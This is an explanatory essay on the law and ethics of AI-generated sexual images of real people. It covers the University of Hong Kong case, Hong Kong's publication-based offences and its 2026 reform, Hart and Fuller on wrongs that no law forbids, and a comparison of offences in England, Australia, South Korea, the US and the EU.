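# Moral wrong and legal violation in AI-generated sexual images

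## Synthetic sexual images and the two questions they raise

A synthetic sexual image is a picture or video, made or altered by AI, that shows someone nude or in a sexual situation that no camera recorded. Newspapers usually call such images deepfakes. The word covers a face moved onto another body, an ordinary photograph altered to remove the clothes, and a scene generated from a written description. A single snapshot from a social media page can be enough source material, and the software is often free.

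A leaked photograph records a real moment, such as someone posing for a partner or being caught by a hidden camera, and then reaches people who had no business seeing it. A synthetic image reveals nothing about the real person's body, because the software fills the body in from patterns in the pictures it learned from. The usual advice, never to take nude pictures of yourself, therefore protects nobody from synthetic images. In CBS News' *AI-generated porn scandal rocks University of Hong Kong*, Doris Chong, who directs Hong Kong's Association Concerning Sexual Violence Against Women, described people who feel wronged precisely because they never took the photos. Yu (2025) reported in *Hong Kong Law Students Pursue Justice Against AI Deepfakes* that the association's crisis centre, RainLily, received 11 requests for help over such images in 2024–25, compared with eight and seven in the two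 years before. These small numbers are a poor guide to how many images exist, since nobody asks for help over an image they have never heard of.

### The acts, the person shown and consent

People talk about "a deepfake case" as if it were one act. Usually it is several, sometimes by different people, and a law may forbid one of them and leave the rest alone. A case may contain any of these:

- Requesting: asking another person to make the image. (Someone who types the request into a tool is already creating.)
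- Creating: making the image or having a tool make it, whether or not anyone else sees it. If the creator shows it to nobody, this is private creation.
- Possessing: keeping a copy, whether one made it or received it.
- Viewing: looking at the image, with or without keeping it.
- Sharing: letting anyone else see or have it. Statutes also say distribution, publication or transmission.
- Threatening to share, often to get money, more images or silence.
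- Supplying the tool: building, running or selling the software that makes the image.

Besides the act, the most important facts are who is shown and whether they agreed. The image may show an identifiable adult, meaning a real person whom others could recognise in it, an identifiable child, whose agreement does not count as consent, or an invented person, who can neither consent nor refuse.

For adults, the question is what exactly they consented to. A woman who posts a beach photograph has agreed only to let her followers look at it. If she lets her partner make a synthetic sexual image of her, she has not agreed to let him send it to his friends. *Improving the Laws on Sexual Offences in Hong Kong*, a 2026 consultation paper from the Security Bureau, proposes treating physical acts in the same way, with a rule that consent to one sexual act does not imply consent to another.

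### The University of Hong Kong case

In February 2025, someone found a collection of pictures on the laptop of a male law student at the University of Hong Kong (HKU). Accounts differ on who it was. Yu reports that the student's girlfriend saw the pictures and told classmates. According to The Star's *Should Hong Kong plug legal gaps to stamp out AI-generated porn?*, three of the women shown told reporters that a friend of the student found the pictures while borrowing the laptop.

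More than 700 files were in folders labelled with the women's names. Some news reports count all of them as sexual images, but Fung (2025), in *Was it illegal?*, followed the women's own statement more closely and included both ordinary screenshots and altered pictures in the total. The images showed around 20 women, including the student's friends, university classmates, girls he had known at primary school and teachers from his secondary school. According to the statement, the student, whom the women call X, admitted under questioning that he had used free online software. Nobody alleged that he had shared the altered pictures.

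The women reported the matter to HKU in March. They said the university proposed a written and a verbal reprimand and cited legal advice that X had probably committed no offence. One of them, "A", told the news agency AFP that staff had said a disciplinary committee could not hear the case, The Standard reported. HKU sent X a warning letter and told him to apologise. The women shared classrooms with him for weeks, until the university arranged a separate session for the last class of the semester.

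On 12 July 2025, three of them told the story anonymously on Instagram. Three days later, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner opened a criminal investigation, and the city's leader, John Lee, said the university must deal with the matter seriously. HKU then announced that X had voluntarily withdrawn from a year-long exchange abroad. The women also complained of sexual harassment to the Equal Opportunities Commission, the city's anti-discrimination body, which told them in early September that the case did not meet the legal definition.

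The criminal investigation seems to have stalled. The latest public information on it is in the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ2*, the record of a question in the legislature on 28 January 2026. The lawmaker Chong Ho-fung noted there that the commissioner's office had taken no further action "so far" because no victim was willing to provide information. The minister who replied mentioned no charge or finding. The women had not gone to the police either. They told Fung they believed existing law did not cover deepfakes.

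Almost everything known about the case comes from the women. AFP could not reach X, and no court has tested the account, but the women are the best source on how it felt to be shown in this way. "Audrey" compared it to someone sneaking into her home, stripping her and taking photographs. "C" stopped posting on social media for a time, and "Emily" now puts a word or two across her face in Instagram pictures to make screenshots useless. Commenters told C that she was ruining a young man's future and should apologise to him. "B", who had thought of X as a friend, believed the wrong lay in making the images and said, "If a line must be drawn, it should be drawn at creation."

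"Janice", another Hong Kong woman, told AFP that someone had sent fake obscene images of her to her friends a few years earlier. She skipped work, was afraid to sleep and had suicidal thoughts, and she never found out who did it. Her distress came from the sharing and from not knowing where the images would turn up next. B and C, by contrast, were distressed even though the images weren't shared, but only because somebody opened the laptop and told them. If nobody had, they would have felt no distress, and it is harder to say whether X would still have wronged them.

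### Why Hong Kong's offences turn on publication

Under section 159AAE of Hong Kong's Crimes Ordinance, anyone who publishes or threatens to publish an intimate image without consent faces up to five years in prison, even if the image is AI-generated. The barrister Michelle Wong told reporters that "publishing" includes giving, lending or selling an image and showing it to another person in any manner. If X had shown a friend the images on his laptop, he would have published them. The case is different if the friend came across the files while borrowing the laptop, so it matters which of the conflicting accounts of the discovery is correct. Eric Chan, a solicitor familiar with the case, doubted that uploading a photograph to an AI tool amounts to publication.

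The offence takes this form because it was meant to address people who used sexual images for blackmail or revenge, as Lau described the government's original proposal in the South China Morning Post. In the typical case, a couple made a real picture together and one of them later sent it round, so the wrong lay in publishing the picture rather than making it. The legislature passed the offence in 2021 alongside others against voyeurism and secretly recording someone's intimate parts, so Hong Kong does punish some people for how they obtained an image. But those offences require someone to observe or record a real body. Neither kind of offence covers a synthetic image made in private, because nobody filmed the woman or published the image, even though she never consented at any stage.

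Lawyers have considered whether other laws apply. Section 161 of the same ordinance punishes access to a computer with dishonest intent, and the solicitor Alex Liu suggested to Fung that it might cover someone who used a computer dishonestly to create such images. Wong disagreed. She said the section applies only to someone who accesses another person's device, and X apparently used his own. Her reading seems better. According to Lau, a court ruling had already stopped prosecutors from using the broader digital offences against voyeurs, which is one reason the city needed new offences. Obscenity law did not help either, since Chan reads it as banning the publication of obscene articles but not their creation or possession.

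Privacy law is less clear-cut. When opening the investigation, the commissioner pointed to the criminal offence of "doxxing", which means disclosing someone's personal data without consent. If X disclosed nothing, the women's evidence could hardly have proved that offence. But Hong Kong's privacy ordinance also contains data protection principles, which govern how people collect personal data and what they may use it for. In its January 2026 reply, the Hong Kong Government accepted that collecting data unfairly, or using it for a new purpose without consent, may breach these principles. Saving a classmate's photographs and feeding them to a program that generates nude images of her looks like a possible breach. No regulator has announced a finding on whether X breached the principles.

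The person depicted could still sue the creator, but Stuart Hargreaves, a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, thinks existing civil claims are a poor fit. A court might find that an image everyone knows is fake does not damage the person's reputation. A claim for deliberately causing emotional distress requires severe harm that the creator intended, but Hargreaves argues that most creators want private gratification or status among people who trade the images. He wants a new statutory claim for putting an identifiable person in a false sexual context without consent.

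The government replied that Hong Kong has no specific offence targeting the production of indecent images of other people. Several other places have created one.

### What the 2026 reform left out

Hong Kong at first seemed as though it might follow. Lo reported in *Hong Kong may widen laws to cover use of AI* that the security secretary, Chris Tang, had said a coming reform of sexual offences could extend to AI. But the proposals his bureau published in the summer of 2026 did not include an offence of creating a synthetic sexual image that nobody publishes. They included a definition of consent, a wider offence of rape, new offences against children and people with mental impairment, and more protection for complainants.

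The age of the project partly explains this. The paper mostly carries out recommendations that the city's official Law Reform Commission published in 2019 and 2022, after a review that began in 2006. The commission kept pornography out of that review because it raises wider issues, such as freedom of expression. It therefore matters a good deal whether a synthetic image of a classmate is classed as pornography. If it is, it belongs to an argument about what adults may make and look at. The women at HKU, and Chong at the crisis centre, see such images as a matter of consent. "Respect for sexual autonomy" is one of the reform's guiding principles, and B complained that X had undermined her bodily autonomy.

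Tang gave lawmakers a narrower answer at the launch. According to The Standard's *HK launches public consultation to target loopholes in sexual offence law*, Tang said that possessing obscene material could already be an offence, but that deepfake images might not amount to sexual assault if nobody distributed them. This is hard to reconcile with Chan's reading of the obscenity law, and it does not establish that creating such images is an offence.

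Within days, rights groups objected that the reform failed to criminalise the creation of intimate images with AI (*'Glaring flaws' in Hong Kong's proposed sexual crime reform*, The Citizen, 2026). Chong's association welcomed the proposals as a whole but asked the government to deal with defendants who plead a mistaken belief in consent (*Hong Kong proposes reforming sexual crime laws*, The Star, 2026). *Proposed sexual offences overhaul extensive but advocacy groups cite concerns* (Ma, 2026) reported the same worry, that an "honest but mistaken" defence could become a loophole. That dispute is about physical acts, but it would arise again if Hong Kong made consent the test for creating an image.

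The Hong Kong Bar Association, the barristers' professional body, supports the reform and presses hard for the rights of defendants in its *Response to Consultation Paper on Improving the Laws on Sexual Offences* (2026), but none of the response's 90 paragraphs mentions AI-made images. When a reporter raised them, the association's vice-chairman said that the law must keep up with the times and that the government would have its own timetable. The vice-chairman also suggested that the government could consider how the review of sexual offences and the work on computer crime might complement each other, according to the Chinese-language Sing Tao Daily (星島日報) article *大律師公會：法例須與時並進 關注深偽技術衍生的性罪行* (2026).

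For now the government has kept the two apart. The technology minister told lawmakers in July that a Law Reform Commission subcommittee on cybercrime is studying deepfake offences and will consult the public later, according to 香港中通社's *香港研以電腦網絡罪行規管深偽等AI內容* (2026), a news agency report. In RTHK's *Law changes on sex offences to be tabled by year-end* (2026), Tang said that the Crimes Ordinance already covered deepfake-related offences and that the justice secretary was leading a broader review of AI offences. The ordinance covers sharing sexual deepfakes and threatening to share them, but not creating them privately.

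The government published the bill on 13 November 2026. *修訂性罪行法案周五刊憲* (2026), an announcement from its news service, records that the government had received 6,228 submissions and counted 99.3% of them as supportive. That figure does not measure public opinion on synthetic images, which the proposals had left aside. After the consultation, the government added a new offence of persistent child sexual abuse and wording to criminalise sexual exposure online, so it was free to go beyond the commission's old recommendations. The announcement mentions no offence of creating a synthetic sexual image. Tang moved the bill's second reading on 25 November, as 陳 (2026) reported in *保安局動議二讀性罪行修例草案*, and the government aims to finish the legislation by June 2027.

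### Was a law broken, and was someone wronged?

The supplier of one of the tools that X reportedly used told visitors to its website that no law prohibited using it for personal purposes. If that was correct in Hong Kong, a user would know something about his risk of prosecution, but not whether he was wronging the woman in the picture. Anyone judging a case has to ask both whether someone broke a law in force at that place and time and whether someone was wronged, because the answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other.

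| Did someone break a law? | Was someone wronged? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A man in Hong Kong sends a synthetic nude of a colleague to a group chat without her consent. |
| No | Yes | A pupil tells a classmate, falsely and to frighten her, that he has made such an image, where no law covers the lie. |
| Yes | No | An adult makes a synthetic sexual image of herself and sells it to willing adults, where the law bans publishing obscene material. |
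| No | No | Two adults agree to make a synthetic image of one of them, lawfully, and keep it to themselves. |

X's case does not fit neatly into any row. If he showed the images to nobody, he probably committed no crime, but he may still have broken the law by breaching the data protection principles. The women say he wronged them by making the images at all. The legal advice HKU cited in March 2025 dealt only with whether he had committed an offence.

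## Whether an act can be wrong when no law forbids it

On 15 January 2026 Alex Davies-Jones, a British justice minister, signed the regulations that would make it a crime in England and Wales to create a synthetic sexual image of an adult without consent. The same day, in *Commencement of Offences Relating to the Creation of Deepfake Intimate Images*, a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Davies-Jones (2026) called this form of abuse "abhorrent and wholly unacceptable". The Ministry of Justice's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought the offence into force on 6 February, so the government condemned the act three weeks before the new offence covered it.

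Most people would find the minister's letter coherent. But it is coherent only if an act can be morally wrong before any law forbids it. A moral wrong here means something one ought not to do, whatever the law says.

### The day before the law

Suppose a man uses AI to make a sexual image of a colleague on 5 February and shows it to nobody. On 6 February, another man does exactly the same to his own colleague. Did the first man wrong his colleague any less?

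The choice of date had nothing to do with either woman. The Act received royal assent on 19 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access) Act including new intimate image-related offences received royal assent*. The government then delayed bringing the offence into force so that the police and courts could prepare. In *Intimate Image Abuse*, a written answer in Parliament, the minister Levitt (2026) explained that new criminal offences normally start 21 days after a minister signs the regulations. If Davies-Jones had signed a week earlier, the offence would have applied to the first man too.

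Anyone who says the first man did nothing wrong because his act was legal must also accept that a signature and a three-week wait made the act wrong. They must accept that another month's delay would have made another month's images innocent, and that repealing the law would make the practice acceptable again. They must also accept that the act is not wrong in Scotland or Northern Ireland, which do not yet have a similar law, according to the online safety charity SWGfL, though both governments are considering one. And they cannot say that Parliament banned the act because it was wrong, since on their view it was not wrong until Parliament banned it.

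In *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that a government can sensibly announce that an act will be a crime from 1 January, but he thought it bordered on nonsense to announce that the act will be immoral from 1 January. He compared this to the headmaster of a new school announcing that a certain way of dressing will be a tradition from next term. Hart accepted that laws can influence morality, and the English offence may in time persuade more people that creating these images is wrong. But that change in opinion would be slow and is not certain to happen, whereas the law changed overnight.

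A more plausible answer is that both men wronged their colleagues and the second man also broke the law. If people have a duty to obey reasonable laws, he committed a further wrong, perhaps against his fellow citizens in general. Arguably, he also wronged his colleague slightly more than the first man wronged his, because she was entitled to rely on the law's protection. Anyone who gives this answer accepts that most of the wrong does not depend on the law, and so has to explain what that wrong is.

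One could also consistently hold that neither man wronged anyone, since nobody saw the images, and that the second man merely disobeyed a law. The change of date does not refute this view, because it shows only that if the act on 6 February was wrong for some reason besides the law, the same act was wrong on 5 February. Whether there is such a reason depends on what making the image does to the person shown.

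An act can also be innocent when the law forbids it. In 1967 Parliament decriminalised private homosexual acts between adult men in England and Wales, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law*. Hardly anyone who now thinks such acts are innocent believes they became innocent in 1967. Those who think the old law was mistaken must be judging the acts by a standard other than the law.

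### What positivists and natural lawyers disagree about

Legal philosophers have argued for centuries about how law and morality are connected, but whether an act can be wrong when no law forbids it does not depend on which school is right.

Legal positivists hold that law is whatever people have laid down as law, by enacting it, deciding it in court or following it in practice (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* gives a similar definition). The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin gave the classic statement: "The existence of law is one thing; its merit or demerit is another." Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, defended Austin and the reformer Jeremy Bentham. He summarized their view as the claim that, unless the legal system itself provides otherwise, a rule does not stop being law just because it is immoral, or become law just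 because it would be a good one. On this view, an act can be wrong even if no law forbids it. In *Justice and Morality*, Hart gives an example close to the present subject. Critics had often called English law unjust because it gave people no compensation when others, such as advertisers, invaded their privacy.

Natural lawyers think that what counts as law depends partly on morality. The next chapter of Hart's book, *Laws and Morals*, sets out the classical version, in which human reason can discover certain principles of conduct and man-made law must conform to them to be valid. The traditional slogan is that an unjust law is no law at all. John Finnis, the best-known modern defender of natural law, takes a more cautious view in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). He treats an unjust law as a defective example of law, which may still be legally valid but lacks the usual moral claim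 to obedience.

The American lawyer Lon Fuller attacked Hart on different grounds. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined a king whose word is the only law and who cares only about himself. The king forgets what he has commanded, so he punishes people who obeyed and rewards people who did not. When he reforms, he starts mumbling his orders, and nobody can understand them. Fuller argued that this king cannot make even bad law until he keeps to his word and speaks clearly, so law has what Fuller called an "internal morality". But Fuller also distinguished order from good order, and a country can have order that falls well short of being good.

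None of these natural-law views implies that every wrong is illegal. They give reasons to deny that some wicked or chaotic rules are law, or to call them defective law. In the University of Hong Kong case, the legislature had never made it an offence to create such images in private, so there was no wicked rule to reject. A natural lawyer cannot supply the missing offence any more than a positivist can.

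Hart and Fuller also argued over a real case. In 1944 a German woman who wanted to get rid of her husband reported him for insulting Hitler in a private conversation, though she had no legal duty to do so. A military court sentenced him to death, but the army sent him back to the front instead. Hart thought the wife's act was legal at the time. Fuller doubted that the husband had broken even the Nazi statutes, which dealt mainly with public remarks. Yet Hart called her act "outrageously immoral" and Fuller called such informers "despicable creatures". Since they agreed that she had acted wrongly despite disagreeing about the law, neither can have based that judgment on the law.

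### Two common mistakes

A legislature may leave a wrong alone for many reasons other than finding the act innocent. In *Justice and Morality*, Hart mentions difficulties of proof, overburdened courts and the cost of enforcement. In Hong Kong, the reform commission had set pornography aside years before these tools were common. Bentham complained of people who reason, "This is the law, therefore it is what it ought to be." The everyday version is "it is legal, so it is fine", and the software supplier in the Hong Kong case encouraged roughly this thought when it told visitors that no law prohibited personal use.

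The opposite mistake is to assume that an act must be illegal because it is wrong. Bentham's target was the anarchist who says that a bad law is not really law, but someone who assumes that a good law must already exist makes the same mistake. A teacher who mistakenly tells a pupil that he has committed a crime has accused him falsely and made it easier for him to dismiss everything else the teacher said. Because of this mistake, a victim may also count on a prosecution that no prosecutor can bring. Where most people consider an act wrong and no law clearly covers it, it is better to say that there is a gap in the law.

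### Wrong in itself and wrong because forbidden

Lawyers have long separated acts that are wrong in themselves (*mala in se*), such as beating someone up, from acts that are wrong only because a law forbids them (*mala prohibita*). Driving on the right in England is the second kind of wrong. Neither side of the road is inherently immoral, but once the law requires people to drive on the left, a driver who ignores it endangers others. As a rough test, an act is wrong in itself if it would have been just as wrong the day before the law forbade it.

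Many rules combine a moral principle with a detail set by law, because law has to be more exact than morality. It is wrong for adults to treat a child's agreement to a sexual image as consent, but that principle doesn't fix the age at which childhood ends. English law draws the line for indecent images at 18, although a person's judgement doesn't mature overnight. A legislature could have defended a slightly different line, but there has to be one. Otherwise every adult would decide who was old enough, and those with the worst motives would set the lowest age. Once the law has drawn the line, an adult has a moral reason to respect it even when the younger person seems mature. Finnis, following Thomas Aquinas, gives this kind of choice an important place in natural law, with morality setting the aim and lawmakers filling in the detail.

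Other details of the law are morally irrelevant. Under the English offence, a prosecutor must normally bring the case within three years of the act. A woman who learns of an image after that deadline has the same moral complaint as one who learns of it sooner, though the courts can normally no longer hear her case.

Someone judging a case should look at the specific part of the statute the person broke, rather than try to classify the whole statute. They should ask whether that part forbids something that was already wrong or settles a point that was morally open.

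### The right to do wrong

People accused of making these images sometimes reply that they have a right to do what they like on their own computer. If they do have that right, does it follow that they did nothing wrong?

Jeremy Waldron argued in "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981) that a person can have a right to do something morally wrong. *Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of Pomona College class notes on the article, separates two meanings of "right". A person is at liberty to do something if they have no duty not to do it. A person has a claim-right if other people have a duty towards them, such as a duty not to interfere. A man who refuses out of spite to visit his dying brother may be acting wrongly, but nobody may drag him to the hospital. He has a claim-right against being dragged there, but no moral liberty to be so cruel. These are compatible because his duty not to be cruel is separate from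 other people's duty not to force him.

Pomona College's outline of the article distinguishes the weaker claim that there can be a right to do wrong from the stronger claim that there must be one. The argument for the stronger claim is that rights protect the most important choices in a life, and people can get those choices badly wrong, so a right that covered only blameless options would protect very little.

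Renée Bolinger disputes this in *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017). She argues that people can make serious moral choices and form their characters without any right to act wrongly, because permissible acts also differ in moral quality. Giving a little to charity and giving a lot may both be permissible, for example, but the choice still reflects the giver's character. She attributes the feeling that we must not interfere to a principle of caution, since we might be mistaken about the wrong, and interfering by mistake may be worse than holding back by mistake. That seems a good reply to the claim that there *must* be a right to do wrong. It is less effective against the weaker claim that there can be such a right, which is enough to show that having a right to do something doesn't settle whether doing it was wrong.

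The right protects people only from some kinds of interference. It may stop the police from searching a man's laptop, but his friends are still free to think less of him. Nor can people plausibly claim the right for acts that violate someone else's rights, so X can't plausibly rely on it if, as the Hong Kong women say, he violated theirs.

### Opinion and mob justice

One objection is that morality is only opinion, whereas law is public and settled. Law is public in that anyone can look up a statute, and a person with power to punish should work from published rules. But law can be less settled than the objection suggests. The Hong Kong lawyers who read the same computer-crime section came to opposite conclusions, and Hart himself called laws "incurably incomplete".

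The first half of the objection proves less than it seems to. Hart deliberately stayed neutral on whether moral rules are truths people discover or attitudes they share, and argued that either way nobody can enact or repeal them. So a reader who believes that morality consists of human attitudes can still accept the change-of-date argument, because people who share those attitudes condemn the act whether it is done on 5 or 6 February. Some moral opinions are also better than others. Moral criticism, as Hart described it, assumes that social rules should not rest on beliefs that can be shown to be false, and that they should protect everyone willing to observe them. A moral judgement that fails these tests is open to criticism, however many people share it.

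The other objection is that if people accept that lawful acts can be wrong, crowds may punish those whom the courts would leave alone. This is a serious worry, particularly online, where an accused person gets no hearing and the punishment has no upper limit. Fuller had a related fear about Germany after the war, where he thought people might have begun "taking the law into their own hands" if the courts had waited for a new statute on informers. But he was worried about leaving a grave wrong without any official response, and he did not suggest that people should stop calling it wrong.

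Judging that someone acted wrongly does not give anyone permission to punish him. Hart observed that moral pressure typically works by reminding people what they are doing ("That would be a lie") and appealing to conscience, though he admitted that it can go as far as ostracism. Much online shaming is also lawful, so someone who thinks that lawful acts are never wrong cannot call it wrong.

### Why punishment cannot reach back and blame can

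The man who made his image on 5 February cannot be convicted of an offence that took effect on 6 February. Parliament would be wrong to make the offence retroactive, because people can obey only rules that exist when they act. A government that could criminalise past conduct could also imprison almost anyone it disliked, since everybody has done something that a later law might forbid. Waldron (2008) explains in *Positivism and Legality* that Fuller therefore listed applying only to future conduct among the basic requirements of law, along with clarity and generality. Fuller noted that retroactive laws can also protect the guilty. After Hitler's men killed more than seventy Nazis in the purge of 1934, his cabinet passed a law declaring the killings lawful.

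Hart called the rule against retroactive punishment "a very precious principle of morality", but he did not think it absolute. In 1949 a West German court convicted the soldier's wife. Hart relied on a mistaken report that the court had declared the Nazi statute void, an error H. O. Pappe corrected in 1960. Hart thought it would have been more honest to pass an openly retroactive law and admit that this sacrificed the principle. Fuller, who worked from the same account of the case, defended the judges but would also have preferred a statute. Both were writing about the aftermath of a dictatorship that had corrupted its own courts. No similar circumstances excuse retroactive punishment in England, where Parliament had approved the new offence more than seven months before it took effect.

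Blame is different because it doesn't apply a new rule. If the image wronged the woman on 5 February, someone who blames the man on 7 February holds him to a standard that already applied when he acted. He did not commit the new offence, but he didn't need a statute to know that she had never agreed, or to guess what she would have said if he had asked. If he had good reason to believe that she had agreed, he deserves less blame or none, but the same is true of the man who acted a day later.

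## Checking the law when the person shown is an adult

A man who made a synthetic sexual image of a colleague in London on 6 February 2026 may have committed a crime, but the date alone doesn't prove it. The answer also depends on how explicit the image is and what he believed about her wishes. If he made it in Edinburgh, the English offence probably did not apply at all. Five questions, taken in order, settle most cases:

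1. Which act does the offence cover: creating, requesting, possessing, viewing, sharing, threatening to share or supplying a tool?
2. Does the image meet the legal definition of an intimate image?
3. What must a prosecutor prove about consent, and about what the accused person knew, believed or intended?
4. Where and when did the person act, and was the law in force there on that day?
5. If no offence applies, does civil law, data-protection law or a platform's legal duty apply instead?

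Asking the questions in this order saves work. If nobody shared the image, an offence of sharing is irrelevant, however explicit the image is. The last question covers acts that are not crimes but may still be legal violations.

### England and Wales

English law has separate offences for creating, requesting and sharing. Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added the creating and requesting offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, as sections 66E and 66F.

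Section 66E makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of someone who does not consent, unless the creator reasonably believes that the person consents. The image must look like a photograph or film and appear to show an adult in an "intimate state". The offence therefore does not cover cartoons, even if the person is recognisable. If the image gives the overall impression of someone under 18, the stricter law on images of children applies instead.

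The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone else saw the image, or that the creator wanted to upset anybody. If X, the student in the Hong Kong case, had made such images in England after 6 February 2026, keeping them to himself would not have been a defence.

Most arguments in court will probably be about consent. A person can consent to a particular image or give a general consent that covers it. Whether the creator's belief in consent was reasonable depends on all the circumstances, including any steps he took to find out. A man who never asked his colleague, and relies on the holiday pictures that colleague posts, would have very little evidence that his belief was reasonable. He could also try to prove a "reasonable excuse". The Act gives no examples of one, and the government must publish a review of how the defence is working within two years of the offence taking effect.

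Editing a real photograph does not count as creation under section 66E if the edit adds no person and shows nothing intimate that the original did not show. Someone who brightens a real nude photograph of a former partner has not committed the creation offence, though sending it to a friend may well be a crime.

The companion offence, in section 66F, covers asking someone to make an image. It applies whether or not anyone makes the image, and wherever in the world the person asked is. Posting a request on a public forum counts, and so does accepting someone else's offer to make an image. Consent here means consent to the request itself, so a woman who lets her partner ask one artist for a picture has not agreed to his asking strangers on a forum.

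Someone who types an instruction into a tool most naturally counts as creating the image, because the requesting offence covers requests made to people. The maximum sentence for either offence is six months in prison, a fine or both. The maximum prison term will rise to 51 weeks if a long-delayed sentencing provision takes effect. The prosecutor must bring the case within six months of receiving enough evidence to justify it, and within the three-year limit on prosecutions.

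Sharing has been a separate offence since 31 January 2024, under section 66B of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*. The offence covers photographs and films that show "or appear to show" someone in an intimate state, so it includes synthetic images. Sharing means giving or showing an image to another person, or making it available to them, by any means. Showing someone the image on a phone is enough. The basic offence requires no bad motive and carries the same maximum sentence as creating an image. The maximum rises to two years if the person shares the image to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or for sexual gratification.

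Threatening to share also carries up to two years in prison, and the prosecutor does not have to prove that the image exists. A pupil over the age of criminal responsibility who falsely tells an 18-year-old classmate "I have a nude of you and I'll post it" may therefore commit this offence. If the pupil falsely claims only to have made one, he has not threatened to share anything.

None of these offences covers possession. A man commits none of them if a friend sends him a synthetic image of a colleague unasked and he keeps it. England's separate offence of possessing extreme pornography would cover only a small minority of such images. However, if someone is convicted of creating or requesting an image, the court can treat the image and the device that holds it as things used in the crime, and so take them away.

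The fourth question can change the answer even within the United Kingdom. As SWGfL notes, the creation offence covers only England and Wales. A student in Edinburgh who makes an image of a woman who lives in Leeds probably does not commit this offence, because the courts normally start from where the accused acted rather than where the victim lives. If he then sends the image to someone in Leeds, it is harder to determine where the act took place, and a lawyer should look at the case.

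Where no offence applies, the law firm Mills & Reeve says that intellectual property, data protection and defamation law might be relevant, but each has a weakness. The photographer usually owns the copyright in the source picture, so copyright usually helps a woman only if she took the picture herself. Data-protection law exempts purely personal or household activity, so it may not reach a man who makes an image at home for himself, although it can still apply to the company that runs the tool. Defamation requires a false statement that damages someone's reputation, so it does not cover an image that only its maker sees.

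### Australia and South Korea

Australia's Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024 makes it a federal offence to use a phone or internet service to transmit sexual material showing an adult, knowing that the adult does not consent or being reckless about whether they do. The offence applies whether a camera or a computer produced the material. The maximum sentence is six years in prison, or seven if the sender also created or altered the material. Creating such material is not in itself a federal offence.

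Most people who make these images use a website, so the law's reach depends on whether using the website counts as transmitting. The user uploads a photograph, and the service sends back a sexual image. The upload usually does not fit the offence because the photograph is not sexual material. A prosecutor might argue that the user caused the service to transmit the finished image, but the longer sentence for senders who also created the image suggests that Parliament saw creation and transmission as separate acts. Treating them as separate seems the stronger reading, and it would leave private creation outside the federal offence.

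The Australian states, which make most of the country's criminal law, can fill that gap. Victoria's Crimes Act 1958 makes it an offence to intentionally produce an intimate image, including a digitally created one, where doing so is contrary to community standards of acceptable conduct. The maximum penalty is three years in prison. The law on the same act may therefore differ between states, so anyone checking an Australian case has to read both federal and state law.

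South Korea's law goes further than any of these. Until October 2024, a prosecutor had to prove that the creator of a sexual deepfake meant to distribute it. The National Assembly then removed that requirement from Article 14-2 of the country's special law on sexual crimes. Creating such an image against the person's will is now an offence in itself, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. Knowingly possessing, buying, storing or watching one also became an offence, with a maximum of three years. The Korean definition covers images that could arouse sexual desire or cause shame. It is wider than the English list of acts and body parts, and its application to borderline cases is harder to predict.

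### The United States

The federal Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, places a duty on platforms and makes it a crime to publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult online without consent. The forgery must look authentic to a reasonable person and show uncovered intimate parts or sexually explicit conduct. The publisher must also have intended to cause harm or caused it, and the image must not concern a matter of public interest. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Act also punishes certain threats to publish, but it does not punish creating or possessing such an image.

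The duty on platforms took effect a year later, in May 2026. A platform covered by the Act must remove a non-consensual intimate image, real or synthetic, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, enforces the duty. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims to report to the FTC any platform that misses the deadline. The agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May.

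A 2024 audit of the social network X gives some reason to expect the deadline to help. Qiwei and colleagues found that reports of non-consensual sexual content led to no removals in three weeks, whereas copyright complaints led to fast removals. The law gave platforms a reason to act on copyright complaints, and the Take It Down Act now gives them a similar reason to act on reports of non-consensual content. But takedown rules do little to stop people determined to make the images. Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) found that a new US regulation did not suppress activity on three forums where people generate them.

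In Texas, section 21.165 of the Penal Code makes it an offence to knowingly produce a sexually explicit deepfake, or distribute one electronically, without the effective consent of the person it appears to show. The legislature created the offence for videos in 2023 and extended it to still images in 2025. Several other states also criminalise creation, but Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, point out that their laws do not define "creator" clearly or consistently. The term could mean the user who types the request, the company that runs the website or the developer of the underlying model.

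A federal civil claim against creators exists only as a bill. The DEFIANCE Act would let the person shown sue anyone who knowingly made the image, shared it, asked for and received it, or held it intending to share it, according to Semblen's bill tracker, *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*. Damages would normally be $150,000, and a label marking the image as fake would not protect the person sued. The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026. The House had still not voted by 17 November, when Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026).

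### The European Union and a comparison of the laws

The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women sets the minimum that member states' criminal law must cover. Individuals are prosecuted under national law, not the directive, so someone judging a case in Lyon needs to check the French statute. Member states must make it an offence to produce or alter material so that someone appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities and then make it accessible to the public, if this is done without consent and is likely to cause serious harm. They must also criminalise threats to do this. The minimum does not cover creating such material without making it public or, on a literal reading, a synthetic image that shows someone nude but not engaged in sexually explicit activities. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to comply, and they may go further.

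The table compares the main offences for images of adults and gives the date of each law. "Not covered" means that the offence does not include the act, though general rules on helping or encouraging a crime may still apply.

| Place | Law and date | Creating | Requesting | Possessing or viewing | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Sexual Offences Act 2003, with creation and requesting added from 6 February 2026 | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered since 31 January 2024 |
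| Hong Kong | Crimes Ordinance, section 159AAE, 2021 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
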